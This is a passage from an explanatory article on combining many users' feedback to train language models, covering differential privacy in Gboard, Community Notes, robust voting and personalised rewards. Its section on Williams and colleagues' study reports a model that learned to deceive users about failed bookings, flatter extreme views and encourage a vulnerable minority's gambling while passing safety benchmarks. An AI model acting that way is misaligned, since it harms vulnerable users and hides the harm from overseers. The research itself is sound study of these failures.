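| 0.5 | 1.6% | 99.3% |
| 9 | 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

So a small $\epsilon$ meaningfully limits one user's influence, while an $\epsilon$ of 9 allows almost any amount of it. In either case, the user's actual influence may be far below the limit.

Whether $\epsilon$ covers one item or all of a user's data matters as much as its value. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) points out that private preference tuning has usually protected single items. If each rating has an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, someone who gives 99 ratings has a combined $\epsilon$ of 9.9, which leaves almost no protection. Adding enough noise to protect all 99 can badly damage the model.

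### A keyboard used by millions

Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, learns from what people type. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) reports that in February 2022 Gboard's Spanish next-word model became its first production model with a formal differential privacy guarantee. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than 20 such models.

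Each training round used at least 6,500 phones. The noise had a standard deviation seven times the length of the longest update a phone could send. After a phone took part, a timer kept it from taking part again for days. In seven languages, the models that re-rank candidate words as people type reached an $\epsilon$ between 5.13 and 9.56, with $\delta = 10^{-10}$. No phone took part more than seven times in training any of these models, so even if all its updates pushed in the same direction, their total was no larger than the typical noise.

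The loss of quality was small. In a live test, users picked the US English next-word model's suggestions 0.39% less often than those of an earlier neural network without privacy protection, but the model's predictions were 0.11% more accurate. Google now requires differential privacy for new Gboard language models of this kind.

These values of $\epsilon$ give only a weak formal limit on one user's influence, and the limit holds only for phones that follow the training procedure. In this design, each phone clips its own update. A hacked phone could skip that step, so an operator worried about attackers would also need to enforce the limit on the server. Some of the models were also trained with secure aggregation, a form of encryption that reveals only the combined update to the server, which makes it harder to check one phone's update.

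Google has since changed the design. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones upload encrypted training data instead of updates. Protected hardware on the server decrypts the data and runs only programs that Google has published in advance, so outsiders can inspect how those programs provide privacy. The phone no longer computes the update, so its owner can send false text but can't choose the update's size directly. Daly and colleagues report faster training and better accuracy with a smaller $\epsilon$, but acknowledge that such hardware has known security weaknesses.

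Simpler tasks allow much stricter privacy guarantees. *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) reports an $\epsilon$ of 0.315 for collecting new words that many US English users type. The system only needs to find common new words, so it loses little by hiding one person's invented word.

### Requiring agreement from people who usually disagree

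Community Notes on X publishes a note on a misleading post only if people who tend to disagree both find it helpful. The system models the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Raters mark a note "not helpful" (0), "somewhat helpful" (0.5) or "helpful" (1). The formula splits each rating into the general level $\mu$, the rater's generosity $i_u$, the note's own helpfulness $i_n$, and a term for how well the rater's viewpoint $f_u$ matches the note's viewpoint $f_n$. The system learns all these numbers from the ratings, and in practice the viewpoint scale mostly captures political leaning. The system publishes a note only if $i_n$ is above about 0.40.

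If left-leaning raters all call a note helpful and right-leaning raters all call it unhelpful, the model attributes most of that pattern to viewpoint, so the note's own helpfulness, $i_n$, is low. Adding 10,000 more left-leaning supporters doesn't raise $i_n$ much, because the model attributes their ratings to viewpoint too. If both sides call the note helpful, viewpoint can't explain the ratings, and $i_n$ is high.

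Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, cite studies finding that notes on X reduce the spread of misinformation and increase trust in fact-checking. Most of the paper's authors work on Community Notes. They also found that a small coordinated group could sometimes fake agreement between the two sides. X has several safeguards against this:

- Raters need a phone number from a trusted carrier.
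- Software looks for groups of accounts with suspiciously similar ratings.
- A published note needs at least four "helpful" ratings from each side.
- The system recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and a note that falls too far must collect more ratings.
- It also recalculates scores using only ratings that X asked people for, and blocks notes whose scores differ too much.

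With the last safeguard, if the system asks only 1% of contributors about a given note, an attacker needs about 100 times as many accounts for enough of them to be asked.

Requiring agreement from both sides makes the system reject or delay many useful notes. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, cite figures showing that X published only 8.3% of notes up to January 2025, after an average of 26 hours. They also ran the algorithm on simulated ratings, where they knew which notes were helpful. When all 2,000 simulated raters judged all 2,000 notes, the algorithm withheld only 1.3% of the helpful ones. When ratings were as sparse as on X, it withheld more than 40% of them in every condition they tried.

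The algorithm also tolerated far fewer bad raters than a median would. When about 12% of simulated raters always marked down helpful notes, it published no helpful notes, even though the bad raters weren't coordinating. The software normally removes raters who keep disagreeing with the final verdicts, but beyond about 12% the bad raters changed those verdicts. These results come from simulations, and X may do better or worse in practice.

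### Limiting each voter's effect

A median limits one user's influence only if enough honest people have judged the same item. If nobody else has scored a video, a single malicious voter's score is the median. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) considers systems with so many items that most voters score only a few. One of the researchers, Lê-Nguyên Hoang, belongs to the association behind Tournesol, a project in which volunteers judge which online videos should be recommended.

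They therefore require that removing any one voter changes each item's score by at most a chosen limit $L$. A group of $F$ voters can then move a score by at most $F \times L$. Their modified median chooses the score $z$ that minimises

$$\frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_n |z - \theta_n|$$

where $\theta_n$ is voter $n$'s score. Without the first term this would be an ordinary median. The first term pulls the result towards zero, and only many voters together can overcome it. With $L = 0.1$, a single voter who gives an item 100 moves it from 0 to 0.1. Ten such voters move it to 1. The five drivers who reported 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 would get only 0.5, because five people aren't enough to establish that the answer is 3.

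Some people score more harshly than others, so the full method, Mehestan, also puts everyone's scores on a common scale by comparing how people scored the same items. Allouah and colleagues prove that Mehestan keeps the limit $L$ and, given enough voters, still recovers preferences on which everyone agrees. If the largest gap between two items' true scores is four times the smallest, and $L$ is 0.1, the proof requires more than 1,280 voters for each item.

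In tests of Mehestan on made-up scores from 150 voters on 300 items, setting $L$ to 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly when all voters were honest, and improved it when some gave random scores. But when honest voters scored very few items, Mehestan did worse than a simpler median. These tests don't show how well Mehestan would work on the live Tournesol site.

### Which safeguards catch a false claim on an obscure subject?

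Companies also use ordinary safeguards, such as capping the number of ratings per account. A cap stops a few heavy users from dominating everywhere, but does less on a subject that only one user rates. In the earlier quarry example, the lorry driver's 200 ratings raised the north road's share of recommendations from 50% to 89%. If the operator counts only five of them, all for the north road, the share still rises to 76%, and even a single rating raises it to 60%.

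Most of the other limits work only if there are identity checks. The limit $L$ and user-level privacy both apply to each account, so someone who opens 100 accounts can have up to 100 times the permitted effect on a score. But stricter checks exclude some honest people, such as those without a suitable phone.

Suppose one user with a single account tries to plant a false claim about a ferry that almost nobody asks about.

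| Safeguard | Would it stop her? |
|---|---|
| Cap on ratings | It weakens the claim, but not if one memory entry is enough |
| Identity check | No, because she has only one account |
| Median of the people who rated the subject | No, if she is the only one |
| Median of all users' model updates | Probably, because most users' updates don't support the claim |
| Limit on each voter's effect, or strict user-level privacy | It keeps her effect small |
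| Agreement across camps | Yes, because nobody else supports the claim |
| Review of shared-memory entries | Yes, if the reviewer can check the ferry company's timetable |
| Tests before release | Only if a test asks about this ferry |
| Rollback to an earlier version | Only after someone notices |

Every method here that reliably stops her without checking the facts would also stop an honest passenger who knows the ferry has changed its timetable. A reviewer with the timetable can tell the difference. For a shared memory, an operator could hold back any new entry that affects other users until someone checks it or a second, unrelated user confirms it. This would delay true reports too, and on an obscure subject there may be no second user for months. Automatic filters like those in Spark could reject obvious abuse, but without an independent source on ferries, they can't distinguish a plausible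 false timetable from a true one.

Tests before release work best against broad failures, and Hillel and colleagues' general-knowledge test missed the claim they had planted. A more promising test would be to ask both the old and new versions questions based on the recent feedback, then have a person check any changed answers that depend on only a few users. A company that releases several versions a day would need to automate much of this.

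Restoring an earlier version of the model limits how long the damage lasts, as it did after the faulty GPT-4o update. But a company that retrains every few hours may discover a false claim dozens of versions later, and going back that far would discard everything useful the model had learned since. In a shared memory, deleting one entry can leave behind rules the system derived from it.

### When the unusual users are honest

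Suppose 60 drivers want a setting at 0 and 40 want it at 1. The more a rule for combining their preferences protects against bad contributors, the less the 40 influence the result.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.40 |
| Trimmed mean, 10% from each end | 0.375 |
| Trimmed mean, 30% from each end | 0.25 |
| Trimmed mean, 40% from each end | 0 |
| Median | 0 |

Suppose 60 users want a value of 0 and 40 want 1. The median is 0, and it would still be 0 if the 40 wanted 1,000, because the median limits a minority's influence by ignoring how far away the minority is. The mean is 0.4, which takes the 40 into account but may suit nobody. The median isn't especially safe here either. If 21 fake accounts asked for 1, the median would jump from 0 to 1, while the mean would rise only to about 0.5.

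No rule that uses only the reports can avoid this problem. Forty honest drivers who want 1 produce the same numbers as 40 fake accounts that ask for 1, so the rule must treat both groups the same way. Software that removes people for disagreeing with everyone else has the same weakness. On Community Notes, a rater who is often right when most others are wrong could look like a vandal.

Clipping affects people with strong needs most, because they tend to ask for the largest changes. If 80 car drivers each honestly ask for a change of −0.1 and 20 lorry drivers each honestly ask for +1, the average is +0.12. A limit of 0.2 reduces each lorry driver's request to +0.2, which reverses the direction of the average change, to −0.04.

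Gboard provides some evidence that strong privacy is harder to achieve for small groups. Xu and colleagues trained a separate model for each language and region, and generally obtained stronger privacy guarantees where there were more phones. They measured these guarantees by $\rho$, which, like $\epsilon$, is smaller when the guarantee is stricter.

| Next-word model | Estimated phones | Training rounds | $\rho$ |
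|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese in Portugal | 0.83 million | 530 | 1.86 |
| English in India | 7.72 million | 1,290 | 1.14 |
| Portuguese in Brazil | 16.6 million | 3,600 | 0.45 |

When there are few phones, each one has to take part in training more often. Portuguese phones took part up to eight times and Brazilian ones up to three, even though the Brazilian model trained for nearly seven times as many rounds. If a model can't reach the privacy target even with as many phones per round as the system can handle, Xu and colleagues advise adding more noise and accepting a worse model. A model for a language with few phones therefore has to be less private or less accurate than one for a language with many. The Portuguese model was still 7.8% more accurate than the simpler one it replaced, so the loss in this case was mainly in privacy.

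Noise that hides one user also hides a handful of users who need the same thing, but it should matter less for larger groups. In Gboard's setup, one phone's updates are no larger than the typical noise, while the combined updates of 1,000 phones pushing in the same direction could be hundreds of times the size of that noise. The noise is therefore a bigger threat to a rare dialect with 50 speakers than to a minority of 40%.

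Some methods reduce the loss of accuracy for everyone. Xu and colleagues first trained Gboard's models on public web text, which saved about 1,000 rounds of private training in one test and allowed a stricter privacy guarantee at the same accuracy. In the newer system, Daly and colleagues collect all the data before training starts, so they can use each phone equally often and space out its turns as widely as possible. This should especially help small populations, because their phones must take part more often.

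If the operator knows which group each user belongs to, it can take a median within each group and then combine the results by population share. For the 60 and the 40 drivers, this gives $0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$, and a single liar in either group changes nothing. But an attacker could control the smaller group's median by adding just over 40 fake members, compared with just over 100 to control the median of all the drivers, though the group would still have only 40% of the weight. The operator also has to think of lorry drivers as a group and ask people whether they belong to it, which some will refuse to say.

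## What happens to users who differ from the majority?

Some users have different needs from the majority, as lorry drivers do when they plan a route. Others have different values, contribute little data, or are more vulnerable than most people to harm from a bad response. Pooling affects each of these groups differently.

People with different values want different responses to the same question. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, gives the example of raters who split 60–40 between direct responses and responses with careful caveats. Averaging favours directness, and the users who want caveats may also be in the minority on formality and length. If people split 60–40 on each of three such questions, and their views on one don't predict their views on the others, only 22% are in the majority on all three. A model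 that always followed the majority would fully suit only those users.

People with different needs often want a response that works, just as everybody else does, but different responses work for them. A blind programmer, for example, needs instructions that don't depend on where things are on the screen. Other people's ratings contain little information about such needs. If both groups rate the same responses, pooled comparisons also hide how much more the choice of response matters to the minority, as they did for the lorry drivers.

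People with little data can gain from pooling if they don't differ much from the rest. Suppose 60% of all drivers prefer the tunnel, but only 50% of the drivers on a small island do. The pooled figure is off by 10 percentage points for the islanders. An estimate from $n$ of their own comparisons has a typical error of $50/\sqrt{n}$ points, so the pooled figure is the better guess until they have made 25 comparisons. If only 30% of islanders prefer the tunnel, an estimate from three of their own comparisons is typically better than the pooled figure.

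Vulnerable users pose a different problem, because they may reward responses that harm them. For example, someone trying to stop gambling might give a thumbs up to a chatbot that tells her she is due a win.

### How much do people disagree?

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and had them talk to 21 language models in late 2023. Participants first answered a survey about themselves and how a model should behave. The researchers then asked each participant to have six conversations: two on anything, two on something that mattered to them, and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four models responded to each opening message, and the participant rated every response on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and links every rating to a profile of the person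 who gave it.

In the survey, participants scored how important various qualities were in a model from 0 to 100. They mostly agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average scores between 86 and 89 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. They agreed less on whether a model should match their values, which had an average score of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. These scores roughly followed a bell curve, so about a third of participants gave a score below 28 or above 80.

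Demographic groups are only a rough guide to these differences. Some groups raised certain topics more often than others, but each of the 22 topics the researchers identified came up among people of many backgrounds. The qualities people called important in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they gave for their choices in conversation. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the particular conversations, models or task design may explain the weak correlation. Still, an operator who relied on a survey to find minority users would probably miss many of them.

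PRISM has few participants from some minorities. The UK and US samples each had at least 300 participants, leaving an average of no more than 27 for each of the 33 other national samples. All participants spoke English, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

Models also seem to systematically mispredict the judgements of minority annotators, even when they capture the majority's preferences well (Fleisig et al., 2023, and Jiang et al., 2025, cited in Gârbacea). We would expect this from training that minimises average error, because being right about the largest group reduces the average most.

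### When is disagreement just noise?

Asking the same person the same question twice helps separate real differences between users from inconsistent answers. In the kidney-allocation data that Wojtowicz and colleagues analysed, 23% of the comparisons repeated a question the person had already seen, and people changed their answer 6.9% of the time. Two people with identical preferences would therefore disagree about 7% of the time, and only disagreement above that level points to a real difference. A model fitted to each person's own choices predicted 92.5% of the repeated comparisons, close to the 93.1% maximum that this inconsistency allows, so individual preferences in this data were stable enough to learn.

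The researchers had only about 69 choices per person for the trolley problems. A simple model of each person predicted just 60% of that person's other choices, compared with 50% for guessing. The people may have been inconsistent, or the model may have been too simple or had too little data.

Some disagreements clearly reflect real differences between users rather than noise. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. One answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another is 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined it to form Malaysia. Both are reasonable, and which one seems natural may depend on where in Malaysia someone lives. The paper also cites a 2024 survey in which young Malaysians split 49–48 on whether to keep special privileges for Malays and indigenous groups or treat everyone equally.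 Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia supported equal treatment. Careless answers wouldn't produce such consistent differences between groups.

Chua and colleagues then measured how often a prompt has more than one widely accepted response. They recruited 20 Malaysians and wrote 107 prompts about local issues, each with three responses from language models. Three participants judged each response as acceptable or not, and could accept all three or none. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by at least two of the three participants. A method that keeps only the most widely accepted response would discard the other acceptable ones.

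That 79% is about what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of responses. If they had done so at random, a given response would have had the support of at least two participants 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have had two or more such responses. The figure therefore isn't evidence that the discarded responses reflected different viewpoints. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, since the researchers found that some expressed coherent local or practical concerns. The study does show that choosing a single winner can discard responses that most people would accept, so a user's preferred response can be discarded even if the user's view isn't unusual. The researchers didn't train a reward model, which could in principle give several responses similar scores.

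### A model that behaved badly towards 2% of its users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) investigated what happens when users reward responses that are bad for them. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and another language model scored how satisfied those users would be. The researchers treated the highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the model on them with KTO, and used the new version in the next round.

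The first experiments assumed that all users were "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval. The model learned to behave badly within a few rounds in all four settings.

| Setting | What won approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Support for a harmful wish, such as to keep gambling | To encourage it |
| Bookings, where the booking tool always failed | Not hearing about the failure | To claim success, or talk users out of booking |
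| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

Most people in therapy probably don't want their therapist to encourage an addiction, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. The majority rewarded good advice, while a minority of "gameable" users rewarded the model for encouraging an addiction. Before each conversation, the model saw notes on the user's background and character. The notes implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that other users made their own decisions.

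Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from these notes. It encouraged their harmful behaviour and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers saw little sign that the effect would disappear with an even smaller minority.

All users shared the same weights, but the model inferred the type of user from its prompt. Pooled training can therefore produce whatever behaviour earns approval from each type of user, rather than the same average behaviour for everyone, if the model can tell the types apart. This resembles a backdoor triggered by a description of a person, except that nobody planted it.

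How the researchers selected training examples may help explain why 2% of users was enough. They trained only on the most satisfying sixteenth of conversations and the least satisfying sixteenth. If they selected from all the conversations together, and the 2% were the most enthusiastic raters, those users could have supplied up to 32% of the positive examples. A product that learns mainly from people with strong reactions could have the same imbalance.

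The model also learned to target gameable users from a clue unrelated to gullibility. In follow-up experiments with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the researchers made favourite colour the only difference in the notes, with red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model picked up the harmful behaviour faster than before, perhaps because the word "gullible" had initially made it more careful. In another version, both types of user began with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others, so its mistakes harmed people who had never rewarded such behaviour.

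Average measurements can easily miss this. If a model gives harmful advice to 2% of users every time and to nobody else, its overall rate of harm is 2%, and a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of those users. A standard benchmark may not include any of them. Williams and colleagues ran two tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language, and the model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model.

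The researchers also tried two ways to prevent the problem. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training barely reduced the harm in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the total, but it improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking setting, though, this filtering stopped the model lying about failed bookings but led it to discourage users from booking, which is harder to detect. A more promising check is to examine the model's responses to users like those it trained on, including small groups, but only someone with access to the training conversations can easily do this.

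The results come from simulated users, and some of the settings were artificial. The researchers wanted to show that this behaviour could emerge, not how often it would. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which models trained on human feedback became better at convincing the real people who judged their responses that wrong answers were right.

Later evidence supports parts of the result. GPT-4o, a commercial model, became sycophantic after an update that trained it partly on thumbs ratings. Kongsilp's customer-service agent got worse by learning from misplaced thanks, much as in the booking experiment. Neither case tested whether a model would single out vulnerable users.

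### Putting the worst-off group first

For users who differ in values or needs, the operator can change what the shared model tries to maximise. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, first prove that a single reward must fit some groups badly. If $\phi$ is the set of feature weights in the pooled reward and $\phi_u$ is the set that would fit group $u$, then

$$\lVert \phi - \phi_u \rVert \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

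Here $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the feedback, $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are, and $D$ is an upper limit on the size of the features. With 80 car drivers and 20 lorry drivers, $\epsilon$ is the same for both groups, so the minimum error is four times as large for the lorry drivers. The researchers call a related theorem an impossibility result, but it sets a minimum loss for each group, which may be small if the groups want similar things.

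Their method has two stages. It first sorts people into groups by alternating between two steps: estimating which group each person's comparisons fit best, and fitting a separate reward to each group. It then trains one model to maximise the result for whichever group does worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(y)\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{start}})\Big)$$

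The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

In one experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, the majority wanted positive film reviews and didn't care about length, while the minority wanted short reviews and didn't care whether they were positive. Training on a single reward produced very positive reviews without accounting for the minority's preference for short ones. The researchers report that their method did better than existing ones with two language models, GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B. However, the film review experiment is an easy case for a shared model, because a short, positive review satisfies both groups.

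The disadvantage is clearer when the groups want incompatible things. Suppose an ordinary route gives a car driver a utility of 1 and a lorry driver 0, while a route that avoids low bridges gives the car driver 0.5 and the lorry driver 1. The model isn't told which kind of driver is asking, so it can only vary how often it recommends each route.

| Rule for 80 car and 20 lorry drivers | Lorry route recommended | Car driver's utility | Lorry driver's utility | Average |
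|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.80 |
| At least 0.3 for each group | 30% | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| No group worse off than with a coin toss | 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Worst-off group first | 67% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Putting the worst-off group first takes a third of the utility from each car driver. It also requires a way to compare the two groups' utilities, which users' choices alone don't provide. Adding 5 to all of one group's reward scores changes none of the predicted choices, but it could change which group appears worst off. The developer therefore has to set a common zero point and scale.

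### Limiting how much anyone can lose

The two middle rules in the table maximise average utility while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to do this in impact space, where $\theta_n^{\top}\psi$ is user $n$'s welfare relative to a coin toss on every question. If $w_n$ is her ordinary weight and $b_n$ is the minimum the operator guarantees her, the problem is

$$\max_{\psi}\;\sum_n w_n\,\theta_n^{\top}\psi \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta_n^{\top}\psi \ge b_n \;\text{ for every } n$$

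The solution is the same as for an ordinary weighted average with weights $w_n+\eta_n$. The extra weight $\eta_n$ is zero for anyone who would be above her minimum anyway. It doubles the lorry drivers' total weight from 0.2 to 0.4. The two routes then score equally, and the minimum determines how often the model recommends each one. If the operator sets the minimum at the highest level everybody can reach together, the method becomes the worst-off rule applied to individuals.

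A minimum of $b_n = 0$ means that nobody does worse than with random answers. In the route example, this forces the model to recommend each route half the time, because there is only one question and the groups disagree on it. A real model answers many questions, and the minimum applies to a user's total, so gains on recipes can make up for losses on routes. The minimum can also be set as a percentage of each person's best possible result.

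The researchers applied the method to the 2,387 chatbot raters in their data. Some people did worse than with a coin toss under both ordinary RLHF and the model with the highest average welfare. The minimum removed these losses, but average welfare fell further as the minimum rose. Most of this drop came from protecting a few people, which kept the model away from what suited everybody else.

A random dictatorship spread welfare more evenly in all four datasets when people's choices were consistent. But it still left some of the chatbot raters worse off than a coin toss would have, and total welfare was 26% below the best possible. Across the four datasets, this loss ranged from 16% for kidney allocation to 42% for the trolley problems.

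It is also hard to tell which individuals harm others. The researchers randomly split each person's comparisons in half and used each half to estimate how much every participant helped or harmed every other. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.90 for kidney allocation but only 0.39 for the chatbot data, where people made an average of 57 comparisons each.

### Can a small group hold everyone else back?

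Under the worst-off rule, the size of a group doesn't matter. If there were one lorry driver and 999 car drivers, the rule would still recommend the lorry route 67% of the time. The car drivers would lose a total of 333 units of utility, and the lorry driver would gain 0.67. To get the same result from a weighted average, an operator would have to multiply her weight by about 500. People with extreme preferences could gain similar influence, because almost anything the model does for others leaves them badly off.

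Errors make this worse when the rule applies to individuals. If 2,387 people were equally well off and the estimates of their welfare contained random errors, the lowest estimate would typically be about 3.5 standard deviations below the truth. The rule would give priority to someone who only appeared to be badly off. Chakraborty and colleagues partly avoid this by protecting groups, whose preferences are easier to estimate. An operator could also require a minimum group size, but this would leave out real groups below that size.

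Lowering the guaranteed minimum takes less from everyone else and still prevents the worst losses. Setting the minimum as a percentage of each person's best possible result also removes one reason to exaggerate, because someone who multiplies all her stated preferences by ten gets no extra protection. She could still lie about what she wants. When Wojtowicz and colleagues let each person lose at most 5% of her best possible result, a small group still accounted for almost all of what others lost.

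The same researchers offer a version that does take numbers into account. It starts from some reference model and lets a user lose out only if the average gain is large enough:

$$\text{her loss} \;\le\; \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\times\text{the average gain}$$

The number $\gamma$ describes how much people are willing to give up for others. At $\gamma = 0.5$, a person can lose at most as much as the average person gains. Suppose the model starts by choosing between the two routes with a coin toss. If it then recommended the ordinary route more often, the 20 lorry drivers would each lose five times the average gain, so $\gamma$ would have to be at least 0.83 to allow this. For one lorry driver among 1,000 people, 0.67 would be enough, because more people gain. Another version limits how much everyone else can lose when the model accommodates one person. There may be no model that satisfies both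 this limit and a high guaranteed minimum.

None of these rules is enough to protect the vulnerable users in the therapy experiment, because they all measure welfare by what people choose or approve of. A user who gives a thumbs up when the model encourages them to gamble would count as badly served by honest advice. If the other users wanted honest advice, the worst-off rule could make the model encourage gamblers more. An operator would therefore need a limit on harmful responses that doesn't depend on users' ratings.

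## Should there be one shared model, and who should decide how users are combined?

If users' ratings don't reliably stop a model from encouraging a gambler, somebody else has to forbid it. People disagree about who that should be, and about whether users who want different things should share a model. Some researchers would keep one model and improve the rule for combining people's preferences. Others would fit a model to each person, with or without limits that apply to everybody. Developers tend to favour written principles that override whatever users reward.

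### One model with a better rule

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* that developers already make collective decisions when they choose whose feedback to collect, what to ask and how to combine the answers. They argue that developers should therefore use social choice theory, which has long studied such decisions. Halpern and colleagues add that if the developer picks the rule for combining answers deliberately, other people can examine it and compare it with alternatives.

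A single model also has practical advantages. An auditor can test it once and learn something that applies to every user, and people who contribute little can benefit from everyone else's feedback. A shared model can still treat users differently if they tell it what they want, as when a driver types "avoid tunnels".

Gârbacea objects that every rule for combining preferences imposes somebody's values. She cites Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method of turning individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet a few reasonable conditions all at once. She concedes that the theorem doesn't apply directly to RLHF, which fits scores instead of combining rankings. Supporters of a shared model can accept her point and reply that it is a reason to choose the rule in public. Their reply is weaker when 60 drivers want the tunnel, 40 want to avoid it and nobody states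 their preference in the prompt, because no rule can then suit both groups.

### A model for each person

Gârbacea argues that pooled training produces a model for an average user who doesn't exist. For example, some people want a technical idea explained in formal notation and others want an analogy, and neither group is mistaken. She says a personal model could serve people with unusual preferences much better without making anyone else worse off. She answers the objection that people seem happy with existing chatbots by saying that they have never tried one fitted to them. She also thinks the cost is manageable, because the personal part can be a small add-on to a shared model, and existing software can run thousands of them on one graphics processor.

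In *Guardian Angels* (2025), the independent writer Gwern proposes a model that emulates one user's personality, values and preferences. The user would decide what was worth doing, and many copies of the model would do it. Gwern argues that the model would be trustworthy because it would share the user's goals. He also argues that it would be harder to trick, because it would act as the user would, and the user would have no reason to obey instructions hidden in a stranger's message. Gwern accepts that this wouldn't solve the larger problems of AI alignment, and rates the argument only as "possible".

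Both proposals depend on a system being able to work out what someone wants from the small amount of feedback she gives.

### How a personal reward works

A personal reward model takes some information about the user as well as the prompt and the response, so the same response can get different scores for different people. The simplest way to do this is to put her past choices into the reward model's prompt. Another is to give each user a few numbers of her own on top of a shared base. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, calculate user $u$'s reward for response $y$ as

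$$r_u(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(y)$$

All users share the same base rewards $\phi_k$, but each user has their own weights $w_{u,k}$. Suppose one base reward measures speed and gives the tunnel 2 and the ring road 1, while the other measures fresh air and gives the tunnel 0 and the ring road 2. A new driver starts with weights of 1 for speed and 0.1 for fresh air, so the tunnel scores 2.0 for her and the ring road 1.2. If she then picks the ring road, one training step on the Bradley-Terry loss, with a step size of 0.5, changes her weights to 0.66 and 0.79. The ring road now scores 2.24 and the tunnel 1.31, and nobody else's weights have changed. A misclick would have had the same effect, so a real system would take smaller steps. Its base rewards also wouldn't have such clear meanings.

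The base rewards and starting weights come from many users. During training, Cai and colleagues adjust each user's weights using a few of her comparisons, then check how well the adjusted weights predict her other choices. They then change the shared base rewards and starting weights so that the next adjustment works better.

Putting past choices in the prompt is easier, but the model may mostly ignore which responses the user preferred. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on the past choices, so that the prompt described a user with the opposite tastes. The reward models kept their original prediction in about 86% of cases. Including the examples greatly improved accuracy on the training data, so the models were using them in some way, but they mostly ignored the labels. Telling one of the models to pay attention to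 the labels didn't reliably help. Wang and colleagues' own method uses each comparison to change a small set of weights directly, and its predictions switched about 78% of the time. The models had only 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, so a large chatbot might use the labels better.

### How much does each user have to contribute?

*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a personal reward model on real users of Chatbot Arena. After a new user supplied 12 comparisons, the model predicted 81.0% of that user's other choices, compared with 78.1% for a pooled model.

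The method supplements those 12 comparisons with a large collection of unrated responses. It predicts which of them each user would like, keeps the confident predictions and trains on them as if they were the user's own ratings. This requires scores that are comparable between prompts, which ordinary training doesn't provide. A good and a bad recipe might score 101 and 100 while a good and a bad route score 1 and 0, so the bad recipe outscores the good route. Xu and colleagues therefore penalise pairs whose average score is far from zero, which pushes both pairs towards 0.5 and −0.5.

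Most of the improvement seems to come from the unrated responses. LoRe, an older method that uses the same kind of personal weights but no unrated responses, reached 78.4%, barely better than pooling.

| Data | People | Feedback from each person | Pooled model | Personal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (Xu and colleagues) | Real, new to the system | 12 comparisons | 78.1% | 81.0% |
| PRISM (Cai and colleagues) | Real, new to the system | About 3 conversations | 64.2% | 65.2% |
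| Reddit summaries (Cai and colleagues) | Real, new to the system | 50 comparisons | 67.8% | 69.6% |
| PersonalLLM (Wang and colleagues) | Simulated | 4 comparisons | 48.8% | 61.3% |

With real people, the gain is between one and three percentage points. The much larger gain with simulated people is hard to interpret, because Xu and colleagues also used PersonalLLM, with a different underlying model and test set-up, and their pooled model already scored 89%. The apparent benefit of personalisation can therefore depend heavily on how researchers set up the test.

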